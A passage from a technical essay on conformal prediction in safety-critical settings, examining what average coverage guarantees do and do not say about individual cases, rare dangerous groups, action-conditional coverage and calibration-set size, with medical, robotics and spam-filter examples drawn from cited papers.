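In Hullman's example, a doctor diagnosing a skin condition uses a neural network that shows the set "eczema, psoriasis" with an advertised coverage of 90%. The doctor wants to know how likely it is that this patient has one of the two, but the theorem gives the share of sets that contain the truth over many patients and many calibration samples. Recht, whom Hullman quotes, calls the guarantees misleading because they conflate the probability that the algorithm is right with the probability that a given prediction is right. A better algorithm cannot simply supply the number the doctor wants, because exact coverage for each individual is impossible without assumptions about the distribution, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*.

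The two probabilities can differ widely. A reader commenting on Hullman's post points to sets that contain a single label, which people will tend to trust most. Suppose the network processes 1,000 photographs and gives 400 of them a single label, which is correct for 320. The other 600 get several labels each, and 580 of those sets contain the correct one. Coverage is 900 out of 1,000, as promised, but a doctor who treats the single labels as certain is wrong about one in five of them.

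Some researchers who use the method concede this too. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) warns that the guarantee holds only on average over many independent, parallel experiments, and that coverage for a specific input in a specific trial "can (and does) vary substantially".

The doctor may also learn that the patient has just returned from the tropics. If she had a probability distribution over diagnoses, she could use Bayes' rule to revise it. *Conformal Prediction == Bayes?* (2025) argues that conformal prediction instead produces a rule for constructing prediction sets, which becomes a distribution only if the user makes a further choice that the theorem doesn't dictate. The theorem therefore doesn't give her a way to update the 90%.

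For some people, the average is the right quantity. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) revisits the psychologist Paul Meehl's finding that statistical rules predict better than clinicians. He argues that one condition of this result is that "individual predictions and decisions are evaluated only on average". Insurers judge their predictions this way, and a regulator who licenses ten thousand warehouse robots is in much the same position. The objection is therefore weaker against a claim about a fleet's accident rate than against using the 90% coverage figure to approve a single manoeuvre.

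### Decisions that change the outcome

Recht next argues that people usually want prediction sets to act on them, and that acting changes the data. If a hospital starts treating patients earlier because of the prediction sets, later patients' outcomes will differ from those in the calibration data, and exchangeability will fail.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) traces this problem to a premise of standard theory, that the outcome to be covered is fixed regardless of what anyone does. A patient who might take a drug has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and only one of them will happen. The sets could be required to cover each potential outcome separately, or the actual outcome under every possible decision rule, or the actual outcome only under the rule that the sets themselves lead to. The paper favours the last, which it calls policy-coupled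 coverage, and provides a conformal procedure for it. This partly meets Recht's objection, but it ties the guarantee to one decision rule, so the guarantee no longer applies if a doctor overrules the recommended action.

Recht also argues that people can often correct a bad decision. If they have several chances, he writes, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct", and single predictions followed by further action are enough for nearly optimal decisions. Andrew Gelman, the statistician on whose blog Hullman was writing, replied in the comments that this may hold for a stream of low-stakes decisions but not for one large decision with little room to adapt. If a forecast gives a candidate 49% of the vote with a standard deviation of 3 points, the single prediction is that the candidate will lose, but the candidate still has about a 37% chance of winning.

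Safety is mostly about irreversible harm, so this part of Recht's case seems the weakest here. It still has some merit before the harm occurs, because a robot that replans at every step has many chances to correct a bad prediction. Measuring people's positions more often may protect them better than a wider margin would.

Hullman thinks nobody can judge a measure of uncertainty without knowing how people will use it and what they would have without it. A hurried doctor who sees four possible diagnoses instead of one might consider a condition she would have missed, though she might also be distracted by diagnoses that don't apply. In a later post, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), Hullman adds that even an interval with a misleading guarantee can be useful if it makes people think more broadly. This is a reasonable defence of showing people prediction sets, but it does little to support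 a safety case that cites 90% coverage. The benefit doesn't depend on that number being right, and only a trial with real users could establish that the benefit exists.

Even a user who trusts the number needs a rule for acting on the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) calls the best way to do this unclear and derives a rule that weighs the worst loss inside the set against a penalty for losses outside it. Suppose that an action costs at most 10 if the truth is in the set and 1,000 if it is not. If coverage of 95% held for the case at hand, the worst possible expected loss would be

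0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5.

More than four-fifths of this comes from answers outside the set. A planner that prepares only for answers in the set would treat the action's loss as at most 10.

### A valid set with no information

Recht also complains that conformal prediction researchers fixate on guarantees and care too little about whether the intervals are useful. He points out that two data points are enough for sets with 95% coverage. With so few points, the threshold is infinite and the procedure returns every possible answer.

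Even a rule that uses no data and no model can achieve exactly 90% coverage. Whatever the input, it returns the set of all possible answers with probability 0.90 and the empty set otherwise. Its output contains the true answer only when it returns the full set, which happens 90% of the time.

Split conformal prediction will produce this rule if the engineer chooses a bad enough score. Suppose the nonconformity score is a random number, drawn afresh for each case and the same for all candidate answers. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. A new case's score has a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold, in which case the prediction set contains every candidate answer. Otherwise the set is empty. The procedure has been followed correctly, and the coverage theorem applies in full.

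The rule also has the stronger property that the doctor wanted, conditional coverage. The random draw ignores the input, so for every patient the set has a 90% chance, averaged over the draws, of containing the truth. Conditional coverage is therefore not enough by itself to show that a system is safe.

If the warehouse robot uses this rule, the predicted region is the whole warehouse on nine trips out of ten, so the planner finds no route and the robot stays parked. On the tenth, the region is empty and the robot drives as if nobody were there. The collision bound from the robotics argument still holds, because the robot hits someone on at most 10% of trips, counting those it never started, even though it does nothing to avoid people on any trip it makes.

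The theorem guarantees only validity, which comes from the procedure, while usefulness depends on the score. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) also notes that the usual guarantee holds however badly the model performs. It stresses a different caveat, that the guarantee averages over calibration sets, so a hospital with an unlucky set can have poor coverage. Researchers who split their data at random and report 90.3% coverage against a 90% target have mainly confirmed that their code works.

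The sceptics' conclusion holds for coverage alone, but coverage together with set size gives some information about the model. In the warehouse example, the region had a radius of 0.6 metres at 95% coverage. A poor predictor would have needed a radius of several metres, so the smaller radius is evidence that the predictor is usually accurate under the calibration conditions. A safety assessor should therefore ask for the set sizes before looking at the coverage rate.

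### Cherian's reply

In *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, Cherian responds to Recht with the example of an admissions officer who wants a range for an applicant's final grade average. The officer might object that the guarantee averages over applicants, and also that it averages over the past students who happened to be in the calibration set. Cherian leaves the first objection to a later post and addresses the second.

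He compares split conformal prediction with what someone who had never heard of it might do. That person would take 100 held-out students, find the error size that the predictions for 90 of them do not exceed, and add and subtract it from each new prediction. The conformal method differs only in its "+1", which raises average coverage from 89.1% to 90.1%.

The correction changes coverage by one percentage point here, while coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three points. If many universities each calibrated on 100 students, about one in seven would have a long-run coverage below 87%. With more data, the correction matters even less, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the spread only in proportion to 1/√n. Cherian concludes that the method's real contribution lies "in the score and the split", meaning a good measure of error and the use of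 held-out data to estimate how large that error gets.

On this answer, the method is a sensible way to estimate a margin of error, but the exactness of the theorem is no longer the main reason to use it. Cherian writes that methods with exact average coverage but large deviations in practice "are not all that practical".

He does find the correction valuable for extreme error rates and small calibration sets, which are common in safety work. Suppose α = 0.01 and n = 100. The naive method takes the 99th smallest error and misses 2/101, or 2.0%, of cases on average. The conformal method takes the largest error and misses 1/101, or 1.0%, half as many. Even with the correction, the chance that the calibration set yields a long-run miss rate above 2% is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

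### Wider intervals and harder cases

Coverage does not show that wider intervals mark harder cases, though readers naturally interpret them that way. Suppose half of all days are calm, with forecast errors never above 2°F, and half are stormy, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 10°F. An engineer divides each error by an estimate of the day's noise, as many conformal methods do, but the estimate is mistakenly higher for calm days (9) than for stormy ones (8). With plenty of calibration data and α = 0.10, the intervals are ±9°F on calm days and ±8°F on stormy days. They contain the truth on all the calm days and 80% of the stormy ones, so overall coverage is exactly 90% even though the easier days have the wider intervals.

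An operator who hands over control whenever the interval is wide would then hand over on calm days and carry on through storms.

*CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) aims to make interval widths more informative by distinguishing noise in the data, such as measurement error, from ignorance due to limited data and the choice of model. According to the paper, most conformal methods capture only the noise. Ignorance is typically largest where training data are sparse, so an interval based on noise alone can be too narrow there even when average coverage is on target.

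They estimate the ignorance with Yu's PCS framework, which stands for predictability, computability and stability. It includes model checks because analysts usually clean the data once, pick the best-performing model and then treat those choices as certain. Under PCS, they can instead clean the data in several defensible ways, train several kinds of model on each version, discard those that predict poorly on validation data, and refit the rest on random resamples. The interval widens where the refitted models' predictions differ. A 2025 extension of PCS by Agarwal and colleagues calibrates the intervals on the examples that each resample left out, so the models can train on all the available data.

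CLEAR adds the two components together. For an input x, the half-width of the interval is

γ · [noise(x) + λ · disagreement(x)],

where the data determine λ, the weight on disagreement, and the usual conformal step sets γ to reach the coverage target. On 17 datasets, the intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two methods that each used only one of the components. Azizi and colleagues had calibrated all three methods to the same coverage, so comparing coverage rates could not have revealed the improvement.

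In the main experiments they chose λ using the calibration data, so the exact conformal theorem does not apply, because it requires the score to be fixed beforehand. A second version uses separate data for the two steps. They also prove that coverage holds at each individual input as the data grow without limit, provided that the noise estimates and enough of the models converge to the truth. Conformal prediction was meant to avoid this kind of assumption about model quality.

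### Misreadings in medical papers

The way papers describe the guarantee can also mislead doctors and researchers. Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) collects misreadings from papers on medical AI. One commentary in *Nature Medicine* begins from "the vital clinical fact that each patient is a unique person" and recommends conformal prediction as a tool "that can produce personalized measures of uncertainty". The set does depend on the patient's data, but "personalized" can also suggest that the 90% is a probability for that patient, which it is not.

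The nonconformity score measures how badly a candidate label fits the model's own output. Other papers wrongly describe it as a measure of how unusual a new patient is, as if it could detect cases unlike the training data. If a network gives "benign mole" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a coffee stain, that label's score is only 0.01. This is well below the threshold, so the label is included, and the doctor sees a short set that looks confident.

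Some papers admit that ordinary coverage fails when the patient population changes, then cite extensions of the method as though these worked under any change without further assumptions. Hullman replies that there is no "knowledge-free" way around the problem. Even the least demanding approach she knows of, by Gibbs and colleagues, requires the user to specify in advance a class of changes to guard against.

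She also faults some critics for dismissing conformal prediction as unreliable for subgroups of patients after considering only its simplest version. More elaborate versions calibrate separately for each diagnosis or group. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that lets the user choose how far to move from an overall average towards coverage for each input. Hullman similarly complains that Recht overlooks these options when he objects that the guarantee is only an average.

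## Whether an average guarantee says anything about the dangerous cases

Suppose that 95% of the cases a system meets are ordinary and 5% are dangerous. If its prediction sets contain the truth in 94% of the ordinary cases and 14% of the dangerous ones, overall coverage is

0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.893 + 0.007 = 0.90.

The system meets a 90% target, yet its prediction sets miss the true answer in about six out of seven dangerous cases. It could miss the true answer in every dangerous case and still meet the target, as long as it covered 94.7% of the ordinary ones.

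An average guarantee limits the miss rate within a group only if the group is large enough. If the overall miss rate is at most α and a group makes up a share d of all cases, the miss rate within the group is at most α/d, because the group's misses are part of the total. At α = 0.10, the limit is 20% for a group that makes up half of all cases and 50% for one that makes up a fifth. Most dangerous situations make up less than 10% of cases, and the guarantee sets no limit on the miss rate in groups that small.

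### Where the misses fall

Misses are often unevenly spread in practice. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tested a spam filter on a standard collection of 4,601 messages, using 999 of them for calibration and a target miss rate of 5%. Over eight random splits, the prediction sets omitted the true label 5.75% of the time on average. The rate was 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam.

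Prediction sets for image classifiers miss the true label mostly when the classifier is confidently wrong. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, sorted images from several large collections by the classifier's confidence and by how highly it ranked the true label. Among images that the classifier got wrong, coverage fell as confidence rose. A confident classifier produces a small set, which is likely to leave out the true label when the top-ranked label is wrong.

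Even a perfect model can produce this pattern if the engineer cares only about making the sets small. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which the input and the answer are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The sensible 90% interval is ±1.64 for every input. But the smallest region that contains 90% of the (input, answer) pairs is a disc with a radius of 2.15. Slicing the disc to get an interval for each input still gives 90% coverage overall, but the most common inputs get ±2.15, unusual inputs get shorter intervals, and the 3% of inputs beyond the edge of the disc get no interval.

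### Why nobody can promise coverage for every input

The obvious remedy is to require conditional coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every input x.

The random rule in the previous section meets this requirement by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten. Lei and Wasserman proved that no method can do much better without assumptions about the data, and Vovk gave a version of the theorem that also applies to labels. Suppose a method has conditional coverage for every possible distribution, and take an input that has zero probability of occurring again exactly. If the answer is a number, the method must return a set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. If the answer is a label, each label must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With 50 possible diagnoses and α = 0.10, the average set therefore contains at least 45 of them. (Strictly, the theorem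 allows exceptions at a collection of inputs with total probability zero.)

The proof compares two worlds that look the same in the calibration data. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input in every world, but in some region of inputs it returns an interval shorter than a metre at least one time in five. Take a patch of this region so small that only one input in a million falls inside it. A calibration set of 1,000 examples then has a 99.9% chance of containing nothing from the patch. Imagine a second world that is the same except in the patch, where the true answers are spread evenly over a kilometre. The calibration data are almost always the same in both worlds, so the method still returns short intervals in the patch about one time in five. In the second world nearly all of these intervals miss, so the miss rate in the patch is close to 20%, which contradicts the guarantee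 of at most 10%.

This argument applies to every method, conformal or not, but only when the guarantee must hold for all distributions, the data are finite, and the input does not recur. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, notes that conditional coverage becomes possible if the distribution is known, or if the user assumes one, as in Bayesian theory. Bengio's bound for single actions depends on such an assumption. If inputs recur, as they do on a form with only three yes-or-no questions, an engineer can calibrate on past cases with the same answers.

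The third option is to assume that similar inputs have similar distributions of answers. Under this assumption, Lei and Wasserman construct intervals whose coverage at each input approaches the target as the data grow without limit. For a warehouse robot, the assumption is weakest in the dangerous cases, because two almost identical camera images can differ in whether a person is about to step out from behind a shelf.

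### Every group above a minimum size

A patient might accept a guarantee for people like her instead of one for her alone. Barber and colleagues therefore looked at a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share d of all inputs. (They write δ for this share.)

A simple way to meet this requirement is to use sets that miss at most αd of all cases. Even if every miss falls in one group of share d, the miss rate in that group is at most αd/d = α. For α = 0.10 and d = 0.05, αd is 0.005, so 99.5% marginal coverage is enough. Barber and colleagues give an example that allows 5% misses in groups of at least 10%, which also requires 99.5%.

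They then prove that no method can do substantially better if inputs never recur exactly. Let L(p) be the average width of the narrowest intervals with overall coverage p that somebody who knew the true distribution could build. Any method that meets the group requirement for all distributions has an average width of at least

the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] · L(1 − cαd).

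The number c allows for methods that use even wider intervals and occasionally return an empty set. For any c, the expression is at least (1 − α) · L(1 − αd). With α = 0.10 and d = 0.05, the intervals must be at least 90% as wide as the best 99.5% intervals.

How much wider a 99.5% interval is than a 90% interval depends on how often large errors occur. If errors follow a bell curve, it is 1.7 times as wide. If they follow a double exponential distribution, which produces more large errors, it is 2.3 times as wide.

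A guarantee for every group requires large prediction sets because "every group" includes groups nobody would think of. Since inputs never recur, one possible group consists of the inputs whose answers turn out to be extreme. Barber and colleagues show that a method with 90% coverage in every group that makes up 5% of cases must also contain at least 90% of the most extreme 5% of answers. It can therefore miss at most a tenth of those extreme answers, or 0.5% of all cases.

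*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still describes these results as fundamental limits. But a safety engineer does not need a guarantee for every conceivable group. The limits are much less severe for a short list of groups chosen beforehand, and the engineer can also check whether a system meets the requirement.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor with a log of past cases can see each prediction set and whether it contained the truth. If an input occurred only once, the log has a single hit or miss for it, and either result is consistent with a coverage rate of 10% or 90% at that input. Data from other inputs does not solve this unless the auditor assumes that those inputs are similar. The auditor also cannot work out how wide the interval should have been. According to *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023),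 there is no informative confidence interval for the quantiles of the answer at a given input without assumptions about the distribution.

An auditor can check coverage for a group because a group contains repeated observations. Lei and Wasserman remark that this is also why a method can guarantee coverage for groups. If 50 of 1,000 logged cases are dangerous and the prediction sets contained the truth in 45 of those 50, measured coverage is 90%. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is above about 80%.

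But this calculation is valid only if the auditor chose the group without looking at the misses. If 100 of 1,000 cases are misses, those 100 form a group with zero coverage, however good the system is. Testing many groups causes a milder version of the same problem. If true coverage is 90% in every group and an auditor tests 200 groups of 100 cases each, about four will have measured coverage of 83% or less by chance. An auditor who finds a suspicious group this way needs fresh cases from it before drawing a conclusion.

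A developer has the opposite temptation, to report only the groups with good coverage. The developer and the auditor can avoid both problems by agreeing on the list of groups before the test. They can list only groups they can identify from the log, so they can include "poor light" only if someone recorded the lighting.

Calibrated probabilities are easier to produce than to check, as Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024) observe in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*. A predictor that always gives the average frequency of the outcome is calibrated, but they prove a lower limit on the error of any method for measuring how far an existing predictor is from calibration.

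### Calibrating each group separately

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group on its own data. In Vovk's spam filter, the groups are the two labels, "spam" and "genuine". To decide whether "spam" belongs in the set for a new message, the procedure compares the message's score for "spam" only with the scores of the spam messages in the calibration set. It tests "genuine" against the genuine messages in the same way. This works without knowing the true label. If the message is spam, its score is exchangeable with those of the other spam messages, so the usual ranking argument applies within that group.

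| Average over eight splits, target 5% | Calibrated together | Calibrated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, all messages | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Misses, genuine email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Misses, spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
| Sets containing both labels | 0.41% | 1.15% |

The two rates are now almost equal, but the rate for genuine email has gone up. Equal coverage does not ensure safety here, because for most users losing a genuine message does more harm than letting a spam message through. Vovk suggests choosing a small α for genuine email and treating a message as spam only if the set excludes "genuine" at that level. The filter then loses at most a share α of genuine messages, on average over calibration samples. Luo and colleagues applied the same logic by calibrating their driver alert only on unsafe episodes.

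Each group needs enough calibration data of its own, and Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100 examples. If a dangerous situation makes up 5% of ordinary use, an engineer who collects data at random needs about 2,000 cases to get 100 dangerous ones. The groups also must not overlap. An engineer who cares about the loading dock, poor light and people carrying loads would have to calibrate each combination of these conditions separately, which gives eight groups, some of them very small.

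### Overlapping groups

Barber and colleagues handle overlaps by computing a threshold for each group on the list and, for a new case, using the largest threshold among the groups that contain it. This guarantees coverage in every group, but a case in several groups gets the widest interval that any of them requires. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès write in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* that the resulting intervals are often far too wide and that the method can take too much computation to run.

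Gibbs and colleagues start from another way of writing conditional coverage. Let M be 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 if it does not. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input if and only if

E[ f(X) · (M − (1 − α)) ] = 0

for every function f of the input. They require this only for a chosen family of functions. If the family contains just the constant function 1, the result is ordinary marginal coverage. If it contains, for each group on the list, a function that equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside it, the result is coverage in every listed group, whether or not the groups overlap.

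To achieve this, the threshold has to vary with the input. For the warehouse robot, it might start at 0.4 metres and increase by 0.2 at the dock and 0.1 in poor light, so a person at the dock in poor light gets a radius of 0.7 metres. A form of regression chooses these amounts so that about a fraction α of each group's calibration scores exceed the threshold. As in full conformal prediction, the procedure repeats the fit for each candidate answer, including the new case as if that answer were correct. This keeps the new case exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the regression is fitted to the calibration cases alone, coverage can fall well short of the target.

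For a list of k groups, coverage in a group of share d is then at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + k/((n + 1)d).

With 1,000 calibration examples and ten groups, the smallest with a 5% share, the last term is about 0.20. At α = 0.10, the upper limit on coverage in the smallest group is then above 100%, so the procedure could be far too cautious there. With 10,000 examples, coverage in that group must be between 90% and 92%. A randomised version of the method achieves the target coverage exactly. In a simulation with one input variable, the method of Gibbs and colleagues met the target on all 55 intervals whose endpoints are multiples of 0.5 between 0 and 5.

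The list of groups cannot grow without limit. Suppose it contains every group of the form "all inputs within some distance of a given one", which seems a natural definition of similar cases. Barber and colleagues prove that if each input consists of more than twice as many numbers as there are labelled examples, a guarantee for these groups requires prediction sets as large as a guarantee for all groups would. With 1,000 examples, a greyscale image of 45 by 45 pixels is large enough, because it consists of 2,025 numbers. Their proof requires the guarantee to hold for all exchangeable data, not only for independent draws.

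Areces and colleagues derive a limit for smaller families. They measure the size of a family by its VC dimension, written v here, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can divide in every possible way. They also hold the calibrated sets fixed instead of averaging over calibration samples. For any way of choosing the threshold, the average gap between target and actual coverage, for the worst member of the family, is in the worst case at least a constant times

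√(v·α(1 − α)/n).

This holds once n is large enough relative to v. The constant is unspecified, so an engineer can't calculate a margin of error from this result, only how the gap scales. Halving the gap takes four times as much data, and keeping the same gap when the VC dimension doubles takes twice as much. The regression used by Gibbs and colleagues already achieves this rate under mild conditions. A better algorithm or more complicated set shapes could improve on it by at most a constant factor.

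### When nobody has named the group

These methods protect groups that somebody has thought of. Kaur and colleagues try to find the weak spots automatically, using the classifier's confidence and a trust score, both of which are available for every new case. The trust score is the distance from the new image to the nearest training example outside the predicted class, divided by the distance to the nearest example in that class. A low trust score with high confidence suggests that the classifier is confidently wrong.

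They then use the method of Gibbs and colleagues to aim for 90% coverage at each combination of confidence and trust. On four large image collections, coverage became more even across cases. On a collection of photographs of skin conditions, coverage across skin types improved even though the method had no information about skin type. These results are encouraging for dangerous cases that appear as unusual images. The method would not help with a dangerous case that looks typical and lies close to training examples of the wrong class, because that case would have a high trust score.

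### A guarantee for each action

An operator wants to know whether an action is safe when the system takes it, and guarantees for groups defined by the input may not show this. Suppose a medical system recommends surgery for 2% of patients, and its prediction sets miss the true diagnosis for half of those patients and 4% of the others. The overall miss rate is 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.04 = 4.9%, which is within a 5% target.

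In June 2026, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, proposed a method that rules this out. The system chooses the action whose worst result within the prediction set is best, and it reports that worst result as a certified level. The required guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X) | the system takes action a) ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

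A separate guarantee for each action means that, whichever action the system takes, the result is at least as good as the certified level with probability at least 1 − α. Nobody can group the cases by action beforehand, because the prediction sets determine the actions, and changing a threshold moves cases from one group to another. Zhu and colleagues give each action its own threshold and fit all the thresholds together, repeating the fit with the new case included under each candidate answer. Their theorem assumes exchangeability and a finite list of actions.

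The experiment used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity) and four actions, one of which was quarantine. With α = 0.05 and results averaged over 40 random runs, the new method was the only one of four conformal methods to reach the target for every action. The other three covered some actions too often and others too rarely, and they never chose quarantine. The new method chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients. It also made fewer critical errors, which are actions that would do serious harm given the true diagnosis.

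The average set contained 3.37 diagnoses, up from 3.25 under the best earlier method. Zhu and colleagues take the small increase as evidence that the guarantee doesn't come from excessive caution. But a set with more than three of the four possible diagnoses would be of little use to a doctor. The sets are large partly because the method is designed to include every diagnosis under which the chosen action would do at least as well as certified. They are therefore better suited to choosing an action than to showing a person what might be wrong. In a second test, on recommending films, the method again met the target for both actions, with a worst-case benefit comparable to that of the best earlier method.

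This approach would suit a robot that can "proceed", "slow down" or "stop", since most of the danger lies in proceeding when it should not. Steering is harder to handle because the possible angles form a continuum. Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing such a range into a finite number of steps, which keeps the guarantee for those steps. However, coverage within each action is still an average. If the robot proceeds 1,000 times and its prediction sets miss the true outcome 50 times, all 50 misses could be at the same blind corner.

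### Settling the matter for one system

Engineers can protect small groups too by making the overall miss rate low enough. To find the highest rate they can allow, they multiply the smallest share of use that matters by the miss rate they would tolerate there. If the warehouse dock accounts for 1% of the robot's work and a 5% miss rate is acceptable there, the overall miss rate must be at most 0.05%. This is practical only if the robot can still find a route around regions with 99.95% coverage.

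If the average guarantee can't show that dangerous cases are covered, the engineers have to name the dangerous groups and measure coverage in each. The hazard analysis is the natural place to find these groups, which should include the riskiest action as well as places and conditions. For each group, the engineers would collect held-out cases, seeking them out if the group is rare, and report the number of cases, the number of misses and the typical size of the prediction sets. Five misses in 100 held-out cases at a dock, for example, would not establish a 5% miss rate there, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 10%.

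The two approaches differ most on dangers that nobody listed, such as people riding scooters. Measuring coverage at the dock and in poor light provides no assurance about scooter riders. An overall miss rate of 0.05% limits the miss rate for scooter riders to 5%, provided they make up at least 1% of cases in both calibration and use.

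## Whether there is enough data for the failure rates that safety requires

An overall miss rate of 0.05% is low enough to protect even a group as rare as the scooter riders, but at that rate the conformal threshold is finite only if engineers have at least 1,999 calibration cases. Even then, the 0.05% is an average over all the calibration sets they could have collected, so the miss rate with the one set they did collect may be higher.

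### How coverage varies between calibration sets

Once the engineers have computed a threshold, the system has a fixed long-run coverage rate. They can't observe it directly, but they can work out how far it is likely to be from the target. Imagine replacing each calibration score with its percentile among all the scores that the system will ever produce. If the calibration cases are independent and no scores tie, these n percentiles fall at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The system's true coverage is the percentile of the threshold, which is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of them. A value at a given rank in such a sample follows a Beta distribution, so

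true coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋

and the brackets mean "round down". Vovk connects this law with results on "tolerance regions" from the 1940s. When (n+1)α is a whole number, the average is exactly 1 − α and the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At α = 0.10, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for 99 examples and about 1 point for 999.

| Calibration examples (n) | Distribution of true coverage | Standard deviation | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
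|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 3.0 points | 83% to 95% |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |

With 99 examples, true coverage is below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. This distribution of coverage requires independent cases, and exchangeability alone is not enough. Tied scores are less of a problem because they can only shift the distribution towards higher coverage, as Angelopoulos and colleagues prove.

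Before collecting any data, engineers can use the distribution of true coverage to calculate the chance that coverage will fall in a chosen range for a given number of calibration examples, n. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a robotics paper, includes this calculation. With n = 99 and α = 0.10, the chance of coverage between 85% and 95% is about nine in ten.

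The number of misses over a limited period depends on chance in both the calibration data that set the threshold and the cases that arise during the period. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) suggests forecasting the number of misses with a Beta-Binomial distribution, which accounts for both. A hospital that calibrates on 99 patients for 90% coverage should expect ten misses among its next 100 patients, with a standard deviation of 4.2. If it knew that its true coverage was exactly 90%, the standard deviation would be 3.

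Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable at α = 0.10, where the miss rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point, a tenth of the permitted rate. At α = 0.001, 999 examples give an average miss rate of 0.1% with a standard deviation just as large.

### Small calibration sets

In December 2025, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues argued in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the usual theorem does not match how a hospital would use the method. The theorem's guarantee is an average over calibration sets, as if the hospital collected a fresh set before each round of predictions. A real hospital would calibrate once, or rarely, and then apply the same threshold to many patients. Researchers often advertise that the guarantee holds for calibration sets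 of any size, and Kladny and colleagues worry that clinicians will take this to mean size doesn't matter.

Kladny and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 images of colon tissue to sort them into nine types, two of them associated with cancer. They divided the remaining images into a calibration pool and a test pool. They then drew many separate calibration sets of between 10 and 200 images from the calibration pool and measured the coverage each one produced on the test pool. The target was 90%. With ten images, the average coverage across calibration sets was above the target, consistent with the theorem, but 19% of the sets produced coverage below 85%. They report that this shortfall disappeared only at 200 images.

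The Beta law gives nearly the same numbers without any image data. With n = 10, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and the chance of coverage below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. The chance is about 11% with 50 images and under 2% with 200. The experiment therefore confirms a known formula, but the criticism of how people use the theorem is sound.

Kladny and colleagues also say that a guarantee for a single calibration set becomes useful only when the set is very large. This seems too pessimistic, because with 200 calibration images and the ordinary threshold for α = 0.10, the formula gives coverage of at least 86% with 95% confidence, which a hospital could act on. Kladny and colleagues exempt several related methods from their criticism, including PAC prediction sets, whose guarantee allows for an unlucky calibration sample.

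*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the same month as the critique and offers an answer to it, though without citing it. The paper deals with fast learned substitutes for slow engineering simulations. Such a model might predict stress across an aircraft, and its errors may differ from one part of the structure to another. Engineers then want a separate calibration for each part, but some parts have very little data.

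They replace the guarantee about average coverage with one about the predictor that the engineers actually have:

P(true coverage ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ.

To achieve this, they find the lowest rank in the sorted calibration scores at which the Beta distribution puts at most δ of its probability below 1 − α. (Their printed equation sets the probability of falling short to 1 − δ instead of δ, evidently by mistake.) With n = 100, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the threshold moves from the 91st smallest score to the 96th. With 1,000 examples, it moves only from the 901st to about the 916th, so the two methods converge as the data grow.

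This makes the intervals wider. At n = 100, average coverage rises to about 95%, and the intervals are about a fifth wider if the errors follow a bell curve. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest accepting a lower minimum coverage or less confidence if the intervals are too wide to be useful.

They describe their guarantee as relevant regardless of the size of the dataset, but guaranteeing 90% coverage with 95% confidence and a finite threshold takes at least 29 calibration examples. With 28, even setting the threshold at the largest calibration score leaves a 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, chance of coverage below 90%. An engineer with 20 measurements from one part of a wing could promise only about 86% coverage at the same confidence. Vovk gave a guarantee of the same form in 2012, but their paper provides software for it and a clear explanation for engineers who had relied on average coverage.

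### Data for strict targets

A miss rate of 10% is far too high for most safety claims. For a stricter target, the smallest calibration set that gives a finite threshold has n = 1/α − 1 examples, and the threshold is then the largest calibration score. As with the driver alert, the chance that the system's long-run miss rate exceeds α is

(1 − α)ⁿ = (1 − α)^(1/α − 1) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

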